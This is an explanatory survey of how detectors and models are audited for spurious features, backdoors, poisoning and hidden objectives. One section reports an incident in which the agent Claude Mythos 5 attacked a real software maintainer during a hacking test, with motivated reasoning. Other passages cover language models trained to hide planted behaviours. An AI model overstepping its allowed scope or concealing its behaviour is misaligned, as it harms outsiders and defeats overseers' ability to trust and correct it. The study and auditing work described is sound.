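Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published models with public code and data. Each tree's fidelity score, which measures how well the tree reproduces the model's outputs, was at least 0.99 out of 1. They studied four of the models in detail, and for each one they ran an experiment after examining the tree.

One was a neural network that separated VPN traffic from ordinary traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. Its makers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Precision is the share of a detector's positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. The F1 score combines the two, with a maximum of 1. Trustee reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test set with a decision tree that used three bytes.

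Someone who knows the format of network packets could see the problem. In this dataset, every ordinary session included an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN sessions did not. From byte 40 onwards, the same position therefore held different information in the two groups. Byte 49, for example, was the protocol number in most VPN sessions but part of a machine's hardware address in ordinary ones. The model could separate the two groups by how the sessions were recorded, without learning anything about VPNs.

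Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble ordinary traffic. The tree would now have misclassified all of them, but the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955 because it had other shortcuts nearby. The score fell only when they altered more of the header, to 0.734 with the first 64 bytes changed and 0.398 with the first 128. Some of that fall may have occurred because the altered sessions were unlike any in the network's training data. Although the tree had matched the network perfectly on the test set, it didn't fully explain how the network worked. It was still useful, because it showed the researchers which part of the packet to examine.

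Much the same happened with a detector of Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak its memory by sending a message that overstates its own length. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and was trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a popular dataset of simulated attacks. Trustee's tree identified every Heartbleed case by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. When the researchers removed that feature, they found that the total time between the server's packets identified the attacks almost as well. The network recordings showed that both values were so extreme because whoever simulated the attack had left the connection open between messages.

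A real attacker could close the connection. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool and packet sizes, but closed the connection as soon as the server had leaked data. The detector caught none of them. Anyone who had looked only at the first tree would have expected the detector to catch them, because they still contained the large packets. The researchers found the weakness because they removed the top feature and checked what the detector would use next.

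The third detector, nPrintML, uses each bit of the packet headers as a separate feature, 4,480 in all, and had an F1 score of 0.999 on attacks from the same dataset. Its tree began with the bits of a counter called time to live. The sender's operating system sets the counter, and each router lowers it by one. In the simulation, the attacking machines were outside the network and the harmless ones inside, and one type of attack came from a machine with a different operating system than the machine used for most other types. The detector could therefore use the counter to predict the label. The researchers repeatedly removed prominent features, including this counter, and retrained the detector. With a single header field left, its F1 score was still 0.990.

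To test nPrintML on a different network, they recorded about 12 hours of traffic at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The detector recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and only 14% of the port scans. The labels came from Suricata, a rule-based detection system that makes errors of its own, but labelling errors could hardly explain why the detector missed every denial-of-service flow. The tree did help to explain the missed scans. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, so the detector had learned to identify scans by the absence of a second packet, but most scans on the campus network had one.

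The last case was Kitsune, which learns what normal traffic looks like and gives unusual traffic a high score. According to its tree, it detected the Mirai attack on household devices mainly by the number of packets sent in a given time. In the simulated attack, infected devices flooded the network with about six times the normal volume. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced the packets out, Kitsune's scores for the attack fell into the range it gave harmless traffic.

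### What the tree added to expert knowledge

These cases show that experts can use a simplified copy of a detector to find serious weaknesses, but not how often other people would find them or whether the same experts would have found them without it. Jacobs and colleagues built the tool, chose the detectors and interpreted the results themselves, and they call for user studies with network operators. They also caution that the seven models are unrepresentative, because few researchers publish enough material for others to reproduce their work.

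Other researchers had already found one of these problems. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simple boxplot method, which flags values outside the usual range, detected the Mirai traffic nearly as well as Kitsune did. This comparison alone suggested that the task was too easy. The campus recording would also have exposed nPrintML's failure without anyone looking at a tree.

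A test on new data can reveal that a detector fails, but only if somebody thinks of the right test. There are many ways to vary a Heartbleed attack, and closing the connection early is not the most obvious. The tree was useful mainly because it showed which variation to try. This helps when new data are scarce, as they usually are in network security because companies rarely share recordings of their traffic.

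Explanations help with only some of the mistakes that make detectors look better than they are. Arp and colleagues listed ten common pitfalls and found them throughout 30 papers from leading security conferences. One is spurious features, which a tree can expose. But a tree won't reveal that a test set contains far more attacks than a real network would, which makes the number of false alarms per real attack misleadingly low. It also won't reveal that information from the test set leaked into training.

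Trustee is also poorly suited to finding backdoors. It keeps the branches that handle the most cases, but an attacker may need to poison only a tiny share of the training data, so a branch for the trigger would be among the first removed. If the engineer runs Trustee on clean data, there may be no such branch.

### Attribution when the trigger is in plain sight

To find out which tools can expose a backdoor, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 of them in an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They used three kinds of trigger, four of each:

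- A patch is a small picture pasted into the photograph. With a smiley-face emoji anywhere in the image, the classifier answered "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- A style is a texture applied to the whole image. In the style of elephant skin, any photograph became ice cream.
- A natural object is something that happens to be in the scene. A fork made the classifier answer "cicada", although only 30.8% of the time.

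Each backdoor was planted by tampering with between one in 3,000 and one in 1,500 of the training images. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, a drop that an engineer would probably not notice without an earlier version for comparison.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and versions of SHAP. They used each method to produce heat maps for 100 images that contained a patch, then measured how closely the highlighted area matched the patch's position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture and has no access to the classifier.

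Most of the attribution methods failed to beat the edge detector, and only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one region of the image after another and records how the score changes. Five other methods, including LIME but not Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP, were modestly better than the edge detector on average.

This test evaluated heat maps without involving people, and a person might notice a smiley face with the help of a noisy map but miss it with a neat one. But the attribution methods also had an advantage that a real engineer would lack, because every image in the test contained the trigger.

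The more basic limitation, according to Casper and colleagues, is that attribution only describes how a model handles an input that somebody already has. If none of the engineer's images contains a fork, no heat map will highlight one. If an image does contain a fork, the engineer can already see that the classifier has labelled a dinner table a cicada, and may not need the heat map.

The second half of that argument is weaker in security. Anyone can recognise a wrong label on a photograph, but a malicious file that a detector has passed as benign looks like thousands of others. An explanation could help by pointing to an odd reason for the benign verdict, but LIME and SHAP often failed to explain benign verdicts in the tests by Warnecke and colleagues.

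### Constructing a trigger that nobody has collected

Feature synthesis starts with an output, such as "cicada", and constructs an input that produces it. A typical method starts with a random patch, pastes it into various photographs, measures the classifier's score for "cicada", and adjusts the patch to raise that score. After many rounds, the patch may resemble a fork, even though nobody gave the software a picture of one.

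Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods, seven from earlier research and two of their own. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from a different method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each backdoor, the participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four backdoors of each kind and over all 12.

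| How the method makes its pictures | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the internal state of an image generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Retrains the generator to produce many patches | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| Searches real photographs for pieces that act like the generated patches (SNAFUE) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Draws an image for the target category, using a small network to produce the pixels | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
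| Adjusts the pixels of a patch directly | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Draws images for neurons inside the classifier, using a small network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Reconstructs a trigger while limiting its size (TABOR) | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Draws images for inner neurons from wave patterns | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Draws an image for the target category from wave patterns | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

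Without the explanatory pictures, participants could only have guessed, so 12.5% is a fair estimate of how often they would have been right. The best methods helped them do much better, and people who saw the top method's pictures were right almost four times as often.

The methods helped people with some triggers and misled them on others, which the averages don't show. With pictures from the retrained generator, all 100 participants identified the sandwich trigger and only one identified the fork. One correct answer in 100 is far worse than guessing, so the fork pictures must have led people to a wrong option. People who saw the output of all nine methods also did worse than guessing on the styles. An engineer looking at such pictures can't tell whether they are helpful or misleading. Combining the methods didn't solve this, and the combination's two-point lead over the best single method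 was not statistically significant.

The test was also easier than a real search. The participants knew that a backdoor existed and had the right answer in front of them. The software was given the target category, out of 1,000, and if a trigger worked only on photographs of one thing, such as wallets, it was given that too. An engineer who only suspects a backdoor would have to repeat the search for every category and then decide which of the strange results was the planted trigger.

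*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest in which other researchers tried to beat the earlier record of 49%. One entry did, using an improved version of the retrained generator. In a separate challenge, specialists using their own tools had to name the triggers of four secret backdoors without a list of options. Two of the five entries named all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and the five entries together got 15 of 20 answers right.

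However, both entries that named all four triggers had compared the tampered classifier with a clean one, looking for anything that affected only the tampered one. This makes sense for an engineer who has a trustworthy earlier version, but it doesn't help a company that bought its detector or whose training data were poisoned from the start.

None of these experiments tried synthesis on a security detector, where it would probably be harder to use. A synthetic network connection is a row of numbers, which is harder for a person to judge at a glance than a picture of a fork, and it may break the rules of the protocol. SNAFUE's approach might transfer best because it searches real material (here, 265,457 pieces of photographs) for whatever triggers the unwanted answer. A malware team could search fragments of real programs in the same way, though it would still have to check that a program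 containing the fragment runs.

### Searching for hidden objectives in language models

In a language model, the planted fault can be a goal or a habit instead of a reaction to one trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the team that could only put questions to the model did not.

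The successful teams used several techniques together. Some searched the training data, and some probed the model with unusual prompts. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, each ideally standing for one concept. Because there were only four teams and they differed in many ways, the exercise is better evidence for giving investigators full access than for any particular explanation method.

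Later researchers have replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the search thousands of times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and secret loyalty to a country. They used four methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models, and trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The search counted as a success if any guess was right.

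The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the target model. It did well on behaviours that show up in everyday answers, such as flattery. The most helpful additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many varied openings for a text, let the target model continue each one, and returned the results. The same technique made no difference when the agent had to write the openings itself.

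Tools that read or alter the model's internals helped less. On one group of models that were comparatively easy to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. A tool meant to push the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

When tested on their own, some of the tools produced output that clearly pointed to the hidden behaviour, but they still failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the agent hardly using the tool, failing to separate the useful output from the noise, or seeing the evidence without forming the right hypothesis. All three could happen to a human analyst, although an experiment on agents can't show how often. These failures are a good reason to judge an explanation by what its user finds rather than by how much information it contains.

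A newer kind of tool describes a model's internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One describes a snapshot of the activity in plain text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. The descriptions therefore depend on measurements of the model's internal activity, unlike the rationales a model writes about itself. But the training does not directly reward a description for being true, so investigators have to confirm its claims by other means.

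On an automated auditing test, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the target model's training data. This matters for people outside the company that built the model, who seldom see that data. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, it indicated that the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

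*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of the monitoring of Anthropic's models in use, but Anthropic's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. It would be rash for a security team with fewer specialists and less access to rely on these tools more heavily than their developers do.

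### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Most of the measured success rates come from faults that researchers planted, which may be unusually easy to find, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Planting tends to create a very strong link between the trigger and the response, while a natural weakness may be a faint tendency spread over many features.

AuditBench provides the clearest support for the objection because it contains the same behaviours planted in different ways. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on documents that described the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrated it. The best tool succeeded about 85% of the time on the models trained on documents, but its overall average of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on those trained on demonstrations. A benchmark with only the first kind of model would have made the tool look excellent. The success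 rate evidently depends as much on the planting method as on the tool, and nobody knows which method best resembles a natural weakness.

The strength of the link doesn't seem to be the only thing that matters, though. In the image classifier, the style triggers worked between 82% and 100% of the time, but averaged over the ten groups, people identified them only about as often as they would have by guessing. The natural object triggers worked less than half the time and were the easiest to identify with the best tools. It probably mattered more whether the software could draw the trigger and a person could name it. Many spurious features in security data would be hard to draw or name. For example, a time-to-live value means nothing to someone who doesn't know how the attack traffic was produced.

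Only planted faults come with a known answer, so researchers can use them to count a tool's misses and false leads. When a tool finds nothing in an ordinary detector, researchers can't tell whether the detector is sound or the tool missed something. When it does find something, people are inclined to accept the finding if it looks plausible.

Researchers can also confirm natural weaknesses, but only one at a time. Jacobs and colleagues confirmed one by predicting that a detector would miss a certain attack and then carrying out the attack. Casper and colleagues similarly used their tool, SNAFUE, to find natural weaknesses in an image classifier that nobody had tampered with. Pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope, for example, could make the classifier label the image a carton. SNAFUE also found working examples of all nine weaknesses of this kind that earlier researchers had discovered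 by hand.

The tool did much worse when the two categories had little in common. In a search for items that would make the classifier mistake clothing for vehicles and other traffic objects, only one of 1,000 candidates worked on at least half of the images. The researchers don't know how many such weaknesses exist, so they can't say what share the tool found.

Planted faults are therefore most useful for ruling tools out. If they are easier to find than natural faults, a tool that misses them is unlikely to do better on natural ones. Casper and colleagues defend the competition on these grounds, as a "basic sanity check". A tool that passes still needs testing on the kind of model it is meant for. A security team could do this with modest effort by planting a backdoor in a copy of its own detector and asking two groups of engineers to find it, giving explanations to only one group. None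 of the studies of network detectors made that comparison.

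## How do investigators trace a model's failure to its cause?

A forensic investigation begins after somebody notices a failure, whereas a search for hidden weaknesses can begin before anything has gone wrong. Suppose an intruder copies a company's customer records while the detector labels the traffic benign. The company has to reconstruct the attack, including which account the intruder used, which machines they reached and what they took. It also needs a separate investigation to find out why the detector gave the wrong verdict.

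Investigators reconstruct an attack from machine and network logs, perhaps using a model to help sort them, but to explain the detector's mistake they need its training data, its saved versions and the exact input it got wrong. The same mistake can have many causes. An attacker may have poisoned the training data or disguised the traffic, the detector may rely on a spurious feature, or normal traffic may have drifted. The mistake may also be one of the ordinary errors that every detector makes.

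### From one wrong verdict to the poisoned data

In *Poison Forensics* (2022), Shan and colleagues set out a way to find the poisoned training examples behind a single observed mistake. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, outline how it works:

1. The investigator supplies one input that the model got wrong.
2. Software groups the training examples by their gradients, meaning the direction in which each example would push the model's parameters during training. Examples that teach the model similar things end up together.
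3. The software makes the model "unlearn" one group. It adjusts the finished model to resemble one that never saw those examples, which is much cheaper than training again from scratch.
4. It runs the failed input through the adjusted model. If the mistake is unaffected, the software treats the group as innocent and removes it from the list of suspects.
5. It repeats the procedure on the remaining examples until it can remove no more. Whatever is left is the suspected poison.

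Unlike the counterfactuals described earlier, this counterfactual test changes the training data rather than the input. Shan and colleagues tried it on six kinds of poisoning attack against image classifiers and malware detectors, and reported precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8%.

The method assumes that the investigator still has the training data and that somebody has noticed a mistake the poison caused. It also assumes that the quick adjustment in the third step has much the same effect as real unlearning. Rose and colleagues found that the two differ considerably and an attacker can exploit the difference.

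Even perfect unlearning can miss the cause if an attacker plants the same poison in two groups of data. Removing either group leaves the other to cause the mistake, so neither appears responsible. Rose and colleagues show that in an idealised setting, duplicating the poison across two contributors' datasets is enough to defeat the test.

### When nobody may look at the training data

Several companies might want to train a shared detector on traffic logs that contain their customers' private information. With secure multi-party computation, each company splits its data into scrambled shares and sends them to different servers, which train the model together although none of them can read the data. This secrecy also makes it harder to identify a contributor who submits poisoned data.

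UTrace looks for the contributor responsible and never reveals scores for individual examples, since those could leak private data. During training, the software stores a compressed gradient for every example at several checkpoints. When somebody later reports a mistake, it computes the gradient for the failed input paired with its wrong label, and compares the two:

$$I(z,\hat z)=\sum_{t\in T}\eta_t\,\frac{\langle g_t(z),\,g_t(\hat z)\rangle}{\|g_t(z)\|\,\|g_t(\hat z)\|}$$

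Here $z$ is a training example, $\hat z$ is the failed input with its wrong label, $g_t$ is the gradient at checkpoint $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the training step size at that checkpoint. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is close to 1 if training on the example pushes the model towards the mistake, and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated.

A contributor's score is the average over its $k$ highest-scoring examples, because an average over all its examples would hardly change if only one in 1,000 were poisoned. On the main image dataset, $k=32$ worked well, while values below 16 weakened the method. Unlike unlearning, this scoring is not affected by whether copies of an example exist elsewhere.

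Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with ten contributors, one to four of whom were malicious. They set the accusation threshold so that the false positive rate on ordinary mistakes was 0.1%. The table shows the percentage of malicious contributors that each method accused for five attacks on image classifiers.

| Attack | Unlearning, one malicious | UTrace, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious | UTrace, four malicious |
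|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Backdoor with many random labels | 22 | 99 | 0 | 95 |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup of images | 92 | 72 | 2 | 24 |
| Correct labels, aimed at chosen inputs | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoor with correct labels | 79 | 35 | 9 | 0.2 |

The second attack favors UTrace, because Rose and colleagues designed it to defeat unlearning and left the design of comparable attacks on UTrace to future work. But UTrace also outperformed unlearning on an attack from earlier research, in which Severi's team used an explanation method to plant a backdoor in a malware detector. UTrace flagged 98.4% of the malicious contributors in that case, compared with 5.9% for unlearning.

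Both methods perform poorly when the attacker slightly changes examples but leaves their labels correct. In the attack on chosen inputs, UTrace flagged none of the four malicious contributors, yet it ranked a malicious contributor first every time. An investigator could reasonably use such a ranking to decide whom to question first, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation.

The investigator also has to trust whoever reports the mistake, because a dishonest customer could submit one chosen to incriminate a particular contributor. Rose and colleagues rely on separate cryptographic safeguards to prevent this. If the company didn't store gradients during training, it would need the original data again, which the contributors may have had to delete.

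### Reconstructing an attack from a provenance graph

To find out what an intruder did, an investigator can start from a provenance graph. Its points are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its links are timestamped events, such as one process starting another or reading a file. From a suspicious file, the investigator can follow the links back to the process that created it and forward to everything that process touched.

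The graph soon becomes too large to read. A detector called KAIROS learns from normal activity to predict the type of each event from the history of the process and file involved. The worse its prediction, the higher the event's anomaly score. KAIROS adds up these scores over 15-minute windows and raises an alert when suspicious windows involve the same processes or files. The analyst gets a smaller graph of the suspected attack, but no indication of which links triggered the alert.

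*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds that indication. It starts from the most anomalous events in each window, gives each link around them a weight between 0 and 1, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to try to preserve the anomaly score with as few links as possible. Links that end up above about 0.7 count as critical, and those below 0.3 as probably irrelevant. PROVEX combines three explanation methods of this general type. One also estimates how uncertain each weight is, which would be useful when either of two links could account for the alert, but the analyst's report leaves these estimates out.

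Dhanuka and Rastogi tried PROVEX on one attack from a public dataset recorded in 2018. The detector, KAIROS, gave high anomaly scores to 10,833 of 118,635 events. PROVEX gave its highest weight, 0.85, to the link showing the web server starting a command shell, which web servers rarely have reason to do. When they deleted that link and ran KAIROS again, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared. Deleting two links with low weights lowered the score by 3% and 1%, and the alert remained.

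Part of the 78% may be automatic, because a window's score is a sum over its events and deleting a very anomalous event also removes its contribution. Comparing these links with equally anomalous ones that PROVEX had given low weights would show whether the weights add anything to the scores KAIROS already provides. Dhanuka and Rastogi did not compare PROVEX with simpler ways of choosing links.

Their paper's subtitle mentions enhancing analysts' trust, but they assessed PROVEX's usefulness with a case study. They compared the alert with and without the explanation themselves and drew on informal feedback from colleagues. No analyst used PROVEX in a SOC, and the researchers say they cannot tell how much faster or more accurate it would make an investigation.

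Like a written rationale, PROVEX's output mixes claims about events with claims about the model. An analyst can use logs to confirm that the web server started a shell, but the weight of 0.85 only describes the detector. In one window after the attack, KAIROS flagged harmless maintenance work because it was rare, and PROVEX highlighted the maintenance events. An analyst might take the highlighting as confirmation of an attack, or might recognise the maintenance and learn something about the detector's mistake.

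### Replaying the failure of an AI agent

An LLM agent can fail through a long series of actions, with no single wrong label to trace. In July 2026, the security team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of AI models' hacking skills. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

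In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it attacked them because it mistook them for part of the exercise.

A replay can test such an explanation. The investigator restores the situation just before the decision, changes one fact, keeps everything else the same and runs the model many times. If Mythos 5 attacked because it treated the maintainer as fictional, telling it that the maintainer is real should stop the attacks. If they continue, the investigator also needs a separate measurement of whether the model registered the new fact.

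Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a version of this design:

1. During a long task, software periodically condenses an agent's record into a summary from which the agent continues. The investigators used the same software to produce a summary of the July run up to the moment before a key step.
2. They replaced words that wrongly described real people and systems as simulated with neutral ones.
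3. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet connection was real.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up the results of its commands, so the replays could not harm anyone.
5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

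They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of evidence, from no added facts to all 16. Because they added the facts in growing, randomly chosen sets, the replays show the effect of more evidence in general but not the effect of any particular fact.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer most of the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

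The investigators understandably stress those three runs, but the other 22 also matter. A direct prohibition in the summary stopped most of the attacks, while no amount of information about the victim had a visible effect. The model evidently took the summary into account, so a general failure to read it can't explain why the other additions made no difference.

### What the replays ruled out

Mythos 5 attacked even without the misleading words in the original summary, so they were not necessary for the attack. A lack of information was not the cause either, because a model that had made an honest mistake about the maintainer should have stopped once the summary corrected the mistake.

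Järviniemi and colleagues also considered whether Mythos 5 was just bad at weighing evidence. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. It gave more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. All the invalid arguments the investigators observed also supported the conclusion that would let Mythos 5 carry on.

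They call this "motivated reasoning", and a further measurement supports that interpretation. In the runs with all 16 additions, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had worked on the task, the more often its answers described the maintainer as simulated, although it had found no evidence for this. Its actions seem to have influenced its stated belief at least as much as the belief influenced its actions.

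Similar behavior to that in the incident also appeared in a separate test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, four other models did so in between 0.3% and 8%, and two never did. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the reasoning of several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

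Other explanations remain possible. The replays were simulations, so a model that recognised this would have been right to think its actions could harm nobody. The investigators excluded GPT-6 Astra from their main analysis of the replays for this reason. In the test with 100 scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The investigators consider the problem small for Mythos 5. They are less sure why newer Anthropic models attack less, because those models also suspect more often that their alignment is being tested.

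The replays also could not reveal what caused the motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Only someone with access to the training process could test this, for example by training comparable models with and without such rewards.

### What a finding needs besides a plausible account

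Since the 1993 *Daubert* case, US federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence have asked whether anyone can test the expert's method and what its known or potential error rate is. These are good questions for an internal investigation too, because a persuasive but wrong explanation can lead an engineer to repair the wrong thing.

Investigators need records of what a model did to test an explanation of its failure. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant.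 It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four again is a useful check on the search, but four known cases are too few to estimate how many incidents it would miss.

To replay a failure, investigators also need the version of the model that failed, which for the January incident was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Missing random seeds can also affect results. Dhanuka and Rastogi could not find the seeds for the original training of KAIROS, so their detector's scores may differ slightly from the published ones.

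Even 25 replays leave a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the true attack rate is 86% to 100% when all 25 runs produce an attack, and about 3% to 31% when 3 do. The prohibition clearly lowers the rate, but 25 runs per condition are too few to report that it prevents 88% of attacks.

Investigators also have to consider an error rate alongside how often the suspected cause occurs. Suppose a company uses UTrace to investigate 1,000 mistakes, only one of which comes from poisoning, by one of ten contributors. If the false positive rate of 0.1% applies to each contributor separately, the 999 ordinary mistakes will produce about ten false accusations, against at most one correct one. A ranking of contributors also always puts someone first, even when the real cause is drift, so the company should look for other signs of poisoning before it accuses anyone.

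The wording of questions can change a finding too. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often answered yes and attacked anyway. Only three showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. An investigator who interviewed Mythos 5 without replaying the task might have concluded that it would never attack someone it had identified as real.

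The model's written reasoning was essential to the AISI investigation, but it is the model's own account of its actions and can mislead reviewers. In one of Anthropic's other incidents, the software that reviews transcripts for misconduct would probably have passed the run as harmless, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Outside review helps with this problem. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July incident, and AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator.

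### Comparing AI agents with human investigators

If AI agents do forensic work themselves, their findings have to meet the same standards. *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (Sudhakaran and Kshetri, 2026) compared ChatGPT with forensic researchers from a laboratory at the Florida Institute of Technology in five scenarios. These were finding malware in copies of computers' memory, identifying the sender of a phishing email, reconstructing a phone user's activity from incomplete data, checking a video for manipulation, and finding an insider threat in access logs.

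They report that ChatGPT made mistakes in all five scenarios and that the human investigators did better in each. For example, it flagged harmless system processes as malware and drew overconfident conclusions about a sender's identity from email headers, which anyone can forge. They then had people check the AI's output and report that this combination worked best in every scenario.

The study cannot support a general ranking. Sudhakaran and Kshetri tested only about 20 cases or prompts, and they chose the scenarios to expose the weaknesses of AI tools. They say they quantified the error rates but give no figures for ChatGPT, the humans or the combination. They also report no times, so their claim that the combination is both fast and accurate is based on their impressions. The human investigators came from their own laboratory, and researchers there also judged ChatGPT's answers, apparently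 knowing who had given each answer. The prompts they quote are a sentence or less, and they do not say how often they repeated them.

In the phone scenario, part of the data was missing. ChatGPT filled the gaps with invented activity, producing a timeline that looked complete, while the human investigator marked them as missing evidence. A forensic team could test this difference properly by deleting known stretches from old case records, giving the records to people and agents many times, and counting how often each reports the gap.

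## How does an analyst's finding become a repair?

An explanation describes a detector but doesn't change its verdicts. To repair the detector, someone has to change the training data, the training procedure, or the software and rules around the model.

Suppose that a malware detector relies on the compiler tag, a field in a program file that names the tool used to build the program. Much of the malware in the training data came from groups that used the same unusual compiler, so the tag predicts the label there. An expert discovers this by tracing the detector's most important features back to the bytes of real files, as *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) proposes. The engineer can then act on the finding in several ways:

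- Correct the labels of malicious programs that the detector missed, and retrain it.
- Ask analysts to label more programs in which the tag is likely to be misleading.
- Retrain the detector with a penalty for relying on the tag.
- Add pairs of nearly identical programs, one malicious and one harmless, with the same tag.
- Delete the misleading examples and retrain, if an attacker planted them.
- Leave the detector alone and add a rule that overrides some of its verdicts.

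### Correcting labels and choosing new ones

A corrected label contains the right verdict but not the reason for it. An analyst may relabel a missed program as malicious because it steals passwords, but the detector can fit the new label by learning some other detail of the file, such as its size. A few corrections among hundreds of thousands of training files may also have little effect.

In active learning, software chooses which cases analysts label, to avoid using their time on cases that wouldn't improve the detector. *Jasmine* (2021), which applies active learning to network intrusion detection, notes that many such methods select the cases where the detector is least certain. These methods are poor at finding mistakes the detector makes with high confidence. For example, if a compiler tag leads the detector to give a malicious program only a 1% probability of being malicious, they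 won't select that program for an analyst to label. An engineer who knows that the detector relies on the tag can instead request programs built with ordinary compilers, whatever their scores.

Analysts also get cases wrong. *Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning* (Kim, Dán and Zhu, 2024) simulates an attacker moving through the stages of a denial-of-service attack. The attacker sets off some of nine types of alert, most of which also go off by mistake. Every 20 minutes, the software picks one alert for an analyst, whose answer is wrong with a fixed probability. If an analyst who never errs calls the alert false, the software doubles its estimate of the chance that ordinary activity set it off and halves its estimate of the chance that the attacker did. It leaves both estimates unchanged after any answer from an analyst who is right only half the time.

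The better of the two selection methods picks the alert that would best help to distinguish an attack from normal activity. With analysts who made no mistakes, it detected the attack 79% faster than always investigating the type of alert that has the fewest false alarms. With analysts who were wrong 40% of the time, it was only 16% faster, or 26% faster against a stealthier attacker.

When the software picked alerts at random and the attacker was stealthy, having error-prone analysts could be worse than having no analysts. Most of the alerts they checked were false, and they wrongly confirmed many of them. The software then needed a higher threshold to avoid false detections, which delayed true detections. The harm disappeared when the researchers had every confirmed alert investigated two more times.

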